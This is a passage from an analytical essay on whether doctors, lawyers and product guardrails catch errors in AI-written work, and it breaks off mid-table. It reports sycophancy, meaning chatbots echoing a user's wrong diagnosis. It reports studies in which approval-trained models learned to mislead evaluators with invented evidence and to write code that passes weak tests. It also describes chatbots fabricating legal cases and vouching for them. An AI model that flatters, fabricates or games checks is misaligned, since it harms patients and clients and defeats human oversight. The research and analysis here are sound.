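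Sycophancy produces only the second situation. The chatbot is wrong because it agreed with a doctor who was already wrong, so no disagreement alerts her to the mistake. Doctors therefore probably catch a smaller share of sycophantic errors than of the errors in these experiments. The same is true of errors that begin with a patient. If the parent of the child with ketoacidosis had written "it's probably a stomach bug" and the model had agreed, the physician would have been asked to approve the same draft, with the parent's message supporting it.

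A trial could directly measure how often doctors catch their own mistakes when a chatbot repeats them. It would record each doctor's diagnosis, then randomly assign the doctor to use a model that is given the diagnosis, use a model that is not, or review the case again without a model. It would then compare the share of wrong first diagnoses that doctors in each group corrected.

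## Why do trained reviewers approve wrong answers?

A reviewer may approve a wrong draft because she can't tell it from a right one, or because she has a doubt that isn't strong enough to make her act. Signal detection theory separates these failures. The first depends on her discrimination, meaning how well she tells wrong drafts from right ones, and the second on her threshold, meaning how suspicious a draft must look before she stops it.

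In Biro and colleagues' simulation of patient messages, physicians missed 65% to 75% of the errors, based on the counts in Epocrates' summary. If an office produced 1,000 AI-written drafts and 2% were wrong, reviewers with that miss rate would let 13 to 15 of the 20 wrong drafts reach clients. To understand what is going wrong when a reviewer misses 14 and stops six, we also need to know how many good drafts she stops.

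| | Good discrimination, high threshold | Poor discrimination, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts stopped, out of 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Right drafts stopped, out of 980 | 10 | 196 |
| Right drafts she would have to stop in order to stop 14 wrong ones | about 100 | about 570 |

The figures are invented, and the last row uses the standard bell-curve version of the theory. A reviewer with good discrimination can catch eight more errors by querying about 90 more good drafts, so it makes sense to tell her to be more suspicious. The same instruction is nearly useless to a reviewer with poor discrimination, who would have to stop more than half of what she reads. She needs better information, more training or drafts that are easier to check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that a reviewer who spots an error also needs an effective way to intervene.

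### Rare errors and long queues

In this example, one in every 50 drafts contains an error, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would still be right 98% of the time. AHRQ warns that people tend to monitor a machine poorly when it is highly reliable, which is called automation complacency, and that they become less vigilant when errors are rare. Both warnings come from older research on automation, not from tests of chatbots.

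Some of these approvals are rational. If a needless query is as bad as a missed error, the reviewer should stop a draft only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely in a wrong draft as in a right one, because right drafts outnumber wrong ones 980 to 20. If a missed error is 49 times as bad, she should stop any draft that looks more like a wrong one than a right one. A missed blood clot is surely worse than 49 needless queries, but the patient suffers from the clot, while the queries take up the reviewer's own time. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, adds that agreeing with an AI can feel safer because an expert who wrongly overrules it has to defend that decision.

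The reviewer also gets misleading feedback. She notices only six of the 20 errors in 1,000 drafts. Unless someone tells her about the other 14, errors will seem less than a third as common as they are, and she may become even less suspicious. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, four of the 18 drafts were wrong, an error rate about 11 times this office's. The true miss rate where errors are rare could therefore be higher than 65% to 75%.

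The volume of drafts makes this worse. Reviewing 1,000 drafts takes about 17 hours at one minute each, but 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, at 20 minutes each. An office that could spare that much time would have little need for the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. It is a position paper based on other people's research, much of it on software developers, so it doesn't give a rate of approval fatigue for doctors or lawyers.

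### More time, more confidence

Extra time helps less than one might expect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

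The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. The list did not help overall, and in the first of two waves, participants who had it did slightly worse.

Confirmation bias is one plausible reason. A reviewer who expects the model to be right may look for support and stop when she finds some. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed four such questions with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong, although their overall gain in accuracy was not significantly larger than the other half's. The finding about wrong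 answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Most of these participants knew little about the questions. They believed the model was usually right but seldom had a firm belief about the answer. A professional knows far more, and a doctor who has examined her patient also knows things the model doesn't. This can matter a great deal. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment, they concluded that people had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked.

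But if the chatbot repeats the reviewer's own mistaken diagnosis, its agreement means she needs stronger evidence before she rejects the answer. She has trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one in this case too, because she is checking it against the same judgement that produced the mistake.

### Does long use wear away the skill to check?

A reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could also decline if she relies on AI for years. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but used it in only some examinations. In examinations without AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the software was introduced,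 and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

Critics proposed other explanations. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The Hospitalist reports that even the examinations with AI had a detection rate of only 25.3%, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

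In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors may sensibly shift their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let the doctors' unaided skills lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

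A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, so the effect may be real but temporary. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

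If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than less able. This would not be very reassuring, because a doctor who consults a chatbot every day is in their position, not that of the Norwegians who had stopped.

People who learn a job with AI may have a different problem. They may never develop an ability because the software does the work that would have built it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls never-skilling. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was particularly large on questions about finding errors in code, a skill reviewers need.

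But AI built to teach can have the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026), trainees who practised stitching kidney wounds with AI guidance still outperformed the control group after the guidance was switched off.

### What training for approval does to errors

Any reliable machine could make people complacent and let their skills fade. Training on human feedback adds another problem because it rewards answers that people approve of, so an error lowers the reward only if the raters notice it.

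Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and raters notice 60 of them. Training then removes 90% of the errors raters notice and none of the others, leaving 46. The model is much more accurate, but a reviewer who notices the same kinds of error as the raters now catches only six of the 46, or 13%, down from 60% before training. The other 40 get past her, just as they did before. Her review adds much less than her old catch rate would suggest, because training has already removed most of the errors she would have caught. An expert who sees errors the raters missed would catch more.

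Raters tend to overlook a response's agreement with the user, or even like it. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in an Anthropic data set were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Ratings can also be unreliable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

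In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training also makes a model's remaining errors more convincing. They used two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers knew which outputs were correct, but the human evaluators had to judge for themselves. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

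| Task and what training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted verdicts of people judging similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

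The models barely improved at the tasks. When the reward was based on chatbot users' preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). When it was based on verdicts on similar answers, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain their mistakes. But they had fewer clues that an answer was wrong. The untrained question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and used more persuasive invented evidence. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the simple tests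 that evaluators tended to write. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the evaluator's first test.

Reviewers often depend on such clues. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5, participants got the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. When there are no contradictions, people may judge by style instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluency, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

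Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary training for approval can make people worse at spotting a model's errors, even when nobody intends it. It doesn't measure how often a current chatbot misleads a doctor, because its models are now obsolete and its evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students rather than professionals answerable for the result.

Later studies found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set about products for sale, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to select evidence from historical criminal trials and rewarded them only for changing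 the recipient's belief. False information and misrepresentation became significantly more common. No sensible company would train a medical assistant with this reward alone, but the experiment isolates the effect of rewarding a model for being believed without penalizing it for being wrong.

### Checkable answers and expert marking schemes

Defenders of newer models can reply that companies no longer depend on reviewers' approval alone. Companies also reward answers that a computer can verify as correct, as in mathematics and programming, and answers that score well on marking schemes written by experts.

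Wen and colleagues' own results support this reply. When they trained models directly on correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. So the problem is what the training rewards, and a better reward can largely correct it.

But the check has to be thorough. The programming model in the main experiment also trained on a checkable reward, passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Much professional work has no thorough check. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a client should settle a lawsuit, and the right diagnosis may become clear only months later, if ever.

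A marking scheme can help counter sycophancy on such questions. If an expert writes that a good answer must raise the possibility of a blood clot, training will reward a model that raises it even when the doctor has suggested pneumonia. But the scheme covers only the mistakes its writer thought of, and a model might earn the mark by mentioning a clot in passing and then endorsing pneumonia.

Adding better rewards also doesn't cancel out the effect of rewarding approval, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve poor work and their approvals become training data for the next model.

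Newer models do seem to give way less. In Manoranjan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted patients' plausible mistakes only a third as often as the average model. This fits the reply, although it doesn't show which change in training caused the improvement. It also leaves a fair number of awkward errors for the reviewer to find.

### Why flattery is harder to notice than an invented fact

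A doctor can catch an invented guideline by looking it up, but when a chatbot wrongly agrees that a patient has pneumonia, the evidence it cites may all be true. The patient may really have a cough and a fever, and both fit pneumonia. The mistake lies in the findings the chatbot left out or played down, so a reviewer who checks the answer sentence by sentence can approve every line. This is close to paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, except that the person misled proposed the conclusion herself.

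An expert's competence also makes sycophancy harder to notice. If a doctor is right in 90% of cases, a chatbot that always agrees with her is right in 90% of cases too, so it looks more accurate the better she is. An invented fact may surprise her because she has never heard of it, but she expects a good assistant to agree with her, and she is usually right to expect that.

A doctor could check whether the model agrees with her too often, but the pattern would be faint even over many cases. If she and the model are each right 90% of the time and err independently, exactly one of them is right in 18% of cases, so they should disagree in at least nine of every 50 cases on average. If the model copies her diagnosis in 30% of cases, the expected number falls to about six. Few doctors would notice three fewer disagreements, especially when disagreement is unwelcome.

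General suspicion of the chatbot is a poor remedy, because the doctor would have to doubt her own judgement every time it agreed with her, and most of those doubts would be wasted. She would do better to ask for the strongest case against pneumonia before asking whether the diagnosis is right. In Recchia and colleagues' study, reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong. However, they were lay people with little stake in either answer, and a doctor may find it harder to take the case against her own diagnosis seriously.

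## What do the records show about lawyers and advisers who sign AI-written work?

Most of the doctors in these experiments risked nothing by approving a wrong answer, because no real patient would act on it. A lawyer who files a document in a US federal court vouches for it personally, and a judge can fine her or remove her from the case for not checking it. If a strict duty is enough to make professionals catch a chatbot's errors, lawyers should catch them. Court records are mostly public, so outsiders can see at least some of the failures.

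### What a lawyer's signature promises

Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a document in a civil case, including people without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know, existing law supports their legal arguments. They may also make a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The duty continues as long as a lawyer relies on the document, so she can't ignore a fake case she discovers after filing.

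The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) explains that judges apply the rule by asking what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so sincere trust in a chatbot is no defence. The order also calls the duty "nondelegable", meaning a lawyer who signs a document can't simply leave the checking to a colleague, however experienced.

Rule 11 does not require a good argument, however. Judge Castel notes in *Mata v. Avianca* that a lawyer doesn't break the rule merely by getting the law wrong, or necessarily by making an argument that is unlikely to succeed. An argument is frivolous only if it has no chance of success. A lawyer can therefore, without breaking the rule, file a poor argument because a chatbot praised it.

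The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the profession's model rules of conduct to generative AI. According to the summary in the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, lawyers must carefully review any AI output they use in court, and those who manage a firm must set policies on AI and supervise its use. The opinion doesn't specify how much checking is enough, because that depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, but it lets lawyers check less as tools improve, and people tend to pay less attention to reliable machines anyway.

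### How often courts find AI errors

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, had recorded 2,334 decisions worldwide in his database of AI hallucination cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill counted 1,492 US decisions among the 2,184 it downloaded from the database on 12 October. Of the US decisions, 885 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers.

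| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October | 361 |

The rise may now be over. Charlotin counted 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered".

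The latest figures will probably grow, however, because Charlotin adds older decisions as he finds them. His database held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Adding the four figures for 2026 gives 2,102. The other 232 in the current total are presumably decisions from 2025 or earlier that he added later. If he adds a similar number to the third quarter of 2026, the decline since the first quarter could disappear.

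The database includes warnings and some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used, so it isn't a count of punishments, although people often read it as one. Vaquill found that only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Among entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

The records also don't show which lawyers are most careless. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Lawyers in small firms have fewer colleagues to check their work, but Pfefferkorn also describes the US profession as dominated by such firms, so they would make up much of the list even if they were no more careless than large ones. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes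 64 of 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers, and warns that these figures don't establish how often either group makes errors.

The optimistic reply depends on the share of filings with invented material that get caught, which nobody can calculate from these decisions. If US lawyers filed 400 such documents in roughly the first nine months of 2026, the 361 decisions would mean that courts and opponents caught about 90% of them, but if lawyers filed 4,000, the rate would be about 9%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also points out that an error enters the record only if someone notices it and the court then writes about it.

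Researchers could find the missing number by auditing court filings, as has been done for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025, and found that preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction. An audit of court filings could also test whether courts catch a larger share. They may, because a lawyer's opponent has more reason to look up a citation than a journal's reviewer does.

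### Asking the chatbot whether its case is real

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to "argue" that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT first answered that this depended on the country, then that bankruptcy did pause it. When Schwartz asked for supporting cases, and then for more, ChatGPT made them up.

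This was partly what Schwartz had asked for. Advocates have to argue one side, and a tool that doesn't help them do so is no use to them. But he needed to know whether any court had accepted the argument, and he worded his request to ChatGPT in a way that showed which answer he hoped for.

Schwartz searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere, and he later vouched for it. Castel could not establish whether Schwartz searched before the first filing or only before a later one. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, read the filing for flow and grammar, then signed it under penalty of perjury.

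The case is best known for an exchange in which Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. Schwartz's first statement to the court suggested that this answer had misled him. In his second, he said he had asked only after the filing, when he already suspected *Varghese* was fake. The answer may therefore have played no part in the original error, but it shows that a chatbot is a poor check on its own work.

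Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because their explanations kept changing, and imposed a $5,000 penalty. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

### Three signatures and no reader

In the Wyoming case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, three lawyers signed motions that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One had written the motions and uploaded them to an AI platform run by his firm, Morgan & Morgan, with requests such as "add more case law". He did not check what it added. The other two, his supervisor and a local lawyer, relied on his experience and reputation, and apparently never received a copy before he filed.

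The second and third signatures added nothing here, because each signer assumed that the drafter had checked the cases. If three lawyers had each independently caught 90% of fake cases, only one fake in 1,000 would have got past all of them.

The errors were also easy to spot. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming noted that the fake citations had no page references and gave only the year, where a database citation would have shown the full date. A lawyer could have noticed this without knowing that anyone had used AI. The court removed the drafter from the case and fined him $3,000. It fined the other two $1,000 each.

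### Using other AI tools as the check

The lawyer in the California Court of Appeal case *Noland v. Land* (2025) wrote his own drafts in an employment dispute, had ChatGPT improve them, and then tried to check the results for errors by running them through other AI tools. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, these were Claude, Gemini and Grok. The lawyer did not read the improved briefs before he filed them.

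Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false. Most of the cases existed, so searching for their names would have revealed few of the errors. One quotation, supposedly from *Schimmel v. Levin*, explained why a party should not be allowed to renew a motion for summary judgment (a request to win without a trial). The real decision doesn't mention summary judgment, which a word search of its text would have shown.

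Using four tools may add less protection than the number suggests, because models tend to share errors, as Zöller and colleagues found in medicine. Also, a chatbot that doesn't look up the decision can judge only whether a quotation sounds right, and the ones ChatGPT invented did sound right. A tool that compares each quotation with the text of the case would be a different kind of check. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker.

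### Leaving a specialist tool to staff

AI tools sold to lawyers still make errors. The lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeal decided in April 2026, avoided the best-known risk, citing fake cases, by using one of these tools, Westlaw's CoCounsel. Vaquill reports that every case in the lawyer's two briefs was real, but that the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided.

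The lawyer had relied on "staff" to supervise the tool's output. The appeals court said this did not meet his obligations and that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher supplies the tool. It credited him for responding promptly and candidly, but still denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

In *Farris*, a person reviewed the AI-written work before it reached the court, which the two signers in *Wadsworth* did not do. But the duty to check belonged to the lawyer, who had the training to recognise a misstated decision. Delegating the review removed much of the expertise that makes human review useful.

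These four cases provide little evidence about whether lawyers can recognise a chatbot's errors, because the people responsible mostly didn't check for them. By contrast, most of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study read the drafts and still missed the mistakes. The court in *Noland* asked that the lawyer responsible personally read and verify every citation. This simple step would nearly always catch an invented case or quotation.

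### Opponents as reviewers

The records also contain evidence for the optimistic view. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers took two weeks after the filing to list seven decisions they could not find. In *Wadsworth*, the defendants raised the possible use of AI within a week. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the city of Cleveland reported four fake cases about two weeks after the other side's brief. Bloomberg Government says that opposing lawyers often find such errors and judges sometimes do.

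An opposing lawyer has a motive to look for fake citations that a tired reviewer lacks, because finding one can damage the other side's case and her client pays her to look. She also starts by assuming the brief is wrong, which protects her from the confirmation bias of people who expect a chatbot to be right. Courts can add a financial reward. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations.

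But the database holds only the errors that someone found, so it overstates how well people catch them. In *Noland*, the opponents answered the arguments on their merits and apparently learned of the 21 false quotations only when the court raised them. According to the ABA Journal, the court cited this when it declined to make the lawyer pay the opponents' legal fees. A Minnesota court later called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's fake citations, and objected to being left as the final check.

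The check also weakens when everyone uses the same technology. Vaquill reports that both sides filed briefs with invented cases in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees. Judges use AI too. Charlotin lists a Colombian decision that a higher court quashed because the judge had relied on false quotations, and Bloomberg Government reports that a senator criticised two US federal judges for publishing faulty rulings.

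Even a diligent opposing lawyer corrects only the mistakes that would help a client's case, so the client also needs protection from mistakes that hurt it. Suppose an employee has a weak claim for unpaid wages and a strong one for unfair dismissal. Her lawyer favours the wages claim, a chatbot agrees, and she never files the dismissal claim. The employer's lawyer will attack the wages claim and has good reason not to mention the dismissal.

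That protection may also come too late. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon court permanently dismissed one side's claims after its lawyers filed briefs citing 15 fake cases. The court and the opponents caught the errors, but the clients still lost their claims. Much legal work also never reaches an opponent. Nobody on the other side reads a lawyer's private advice to reject a settlement, or a will while its author is alive to correct it.

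### Weak arguments with real citations

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one. The real case will turn up in a database search, and a quick skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

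Lawyers can also remove the visible error and leave the underlying one. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in a brief, and the other side filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The defendants noticed this too, but they already had a reason to read that brief closely. A brief that misdescribed cases without ever using quotation marks might have attracted less attention.

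Sycophancy can produce a brief that is one-sided even though its descriptions are accurate, like the earlier case for pneumonia. The chatbot tells a lawyer that her argument is strong and leaves out the decision that defeats it. Every citation passes the check that the *Noland* court demanded. If she loses, the judge will reject the argument without asking why she was confident in it, because lawyers often lose with weak arguments.

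The brief in *Noland* argued that the trial court had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment. California's Supreme Court had decided the opposite in 2005, in *Le Francois v. Goel*, so the argument would have failed even if every quotation had been accurate. The California Court of Appeal said the appeal was otherwise unremarkable and would not normally have warranted publication, but it published the opinion as a warning about the fabrications. The weak argument alone would not have made the case known, whether or not ChatGPT had encouraged it.

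One of Charlotin's entries comes closer to showing a chatbot favour the side its user wants. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer found cases himself, entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the arguments in his favour. The resulting filing contained three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. The request was normal for an advocate, and it did not call for the arguments against him. But the case is in the database because of the fabrications, and it would probably not be there if ChatGPT had only given him a one-sided account of real decisions.

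The opposing lawyer is still a safeguard in such cases, because her main job is to attack weak arguments. She would probably have found *Le Francois*. But she can't give the client back the months and legal fees spent on a case that a franker assistant might have advised against.

### Consultants and financial advisers

Consultants' work reaches the public less often than lawyers' work, and consultants have no equivalent of Rule 11. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to partially refund the Australian government for a report that had cost A$440,000. Willison (2025) quotes a news report that it contained several errors and that Deloitte had admitted using generative AI to help produce it. In June 2026, a major KPMG report on AI was found to be full of AI hallucinations, according to Hale (2026).

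The two reports show that a large firm's name on the cover doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the contents, though they can't show how often consultants miss AI errors. As with lawyers, the errors that become known are the ones an outsider can verify. A reader can look up a cited source and find that it doesn't exist. It is harder to tell whether a consultant recommended a reorganisation because the evidence favoured it or because the client's chief executive had already proposed it and a chatbot agreed. Consultants were under pressure to please their clients long before chatbots, so the client may not be suspicious of a consultant who agrees with them either.

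Financial advice has the same difficulty, and there is usually no opponent who would benefit from pointing out its flaws. Clients pay an adviser because they can't easily judge recommendations themselves. Regulators can inspect an adviser's files, but if they check only whether the adviser approved a recommendation, they won't learn whether the adviser examined it or merely accepted what the software proposed.

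The closest evidence on sycophancy comes from Zhao and colleagues' tests on company filings. No adviser reviewed the output, so the tests measured how often the model erred but not how often a professional would catch the errors. To measure that, researchers would have to give working advisers a client's file and a recommendation that wrongly echoes the client's idea, then count how many advisers object.

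Outcomes are a poor substitute for such a test. Suppose a man close to retirement wants to move his whole pension into technology shares, and his adviser signs a persuasive letter that her software drafted in support of the plan. If the shares rise, he will think she advised him well. If they fall, she can blame the market, and the letter will contain no false quotation for anyone to find.

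## Do product guardrails catch what people miss?

When a woman asks ChatGPT at two in the morning whether her chest pain is just heartburn, no doctor reads the reply before she does. The product's guardrails are the only check. Unlike a human reviewer, they can run at all hours and cover every conversation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Many of them have few other people to ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week from underserved rural areas of the US, and *Between Help and Harm* reports that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000.

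This reach is the optimist's best answer to the problem of coverage. The catch rate depends on what each guardrail can detect.

### What each guardrail responds to

| Guardrail | How it works | If the chatbot wrongly agrees that the pain is heartburn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal or referral | Training teaches the model to decline some requests or to send the user to a doctor | Helps only if the model still treats the pain as a possible emergency |
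| System instructions | The developer adds standing text to every conversation, such as a rule about chest pain | Helps if the text covers her symptoms and the model follows it |
| Classifier | Separate software scores messages for risk, and can show a crisis banner, block a reply or switch to another model | Helps if it looks for medical emergencies, but a suicide classifier finds nothing |
| Retrieved sources | The product looks up documents, and the model answers from them | May find a page about heartburn as easily as one about heart attacks |
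| Disclaimer | The product displays a fixed warning | Appears whether the answer is right or wrong |
| Subject limit | The product declines whole subjects, such as diagnosis | Blocks the wrong answer, and would also block a right one |

Trained refusals and system instructions operate inside the model talking to the user, so they can fail along with it. A model that accepts the heartburn explanation no longer has much reason to send her to hospital. In Peng and colleagues' emergency room simulation, many models gave in even though their instructions included the relevant guideline. A separate classifier is closer to a second opinion, because its developer can design it to ignore the user's arguments.

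### Why a dangerous topic is easier to detect than misplaced agreement

A message about an overdose usually contains words that mark it as dangerous, and a classifier can learn them from examples. Misplaced agreement can't be recognized by its wording. "Yes, that sounds like heartburn" is the right reply to many people and a dangerous one to a few. To tell these cases apart, the software would have to identify the cause of each person's pain, and a company with software that could do that would use it to write the original reply.

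A product could instead check whether the user's opinion influenced the reply by answering her question again without the word "heartburn" and comparing the two replies. If only the second reply mentions a heart attack, her guess has probably changed the advice. But this would roughly double the cost of each answer, and it wouldn't show which reply was right, since a patient's own guess can be informative. Related measures, such as Zhao and colleagues' removal of notes about the user's beliefs and Chen and colleagues' training in refusals, have only partly worked.

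A classifier that detects dangerous topics can produce mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users describes an emergency, and a classifier flags 95% of those users and 5% of the rest. It would flag 285,000 users with emergencies and about 15 million without, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more emergencies.

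In psychiatry, chatbots lean heavily towards caution. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 invented cases and asked how soon the person needed care. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. In the emergencies they missed, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because the message described no suicidal intent or current violence. They apparently gave too much weight to the best-known signs of a crisis.

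These are good results for a difficult task, but each message contained every relevant fact and was typically about 560 words long, probably more than most people in distress would type. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft's AI division.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently they should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later and report the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

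The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying whether the patient was a man or a woman, was Black or white, faced an obstacle such as a lack of transport, and mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, the product had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had decided the right answers from clinical guidelines, choosing a single level for half of the vignettes and accepting either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

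For the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale:

| Right advice | Responses | Correct |
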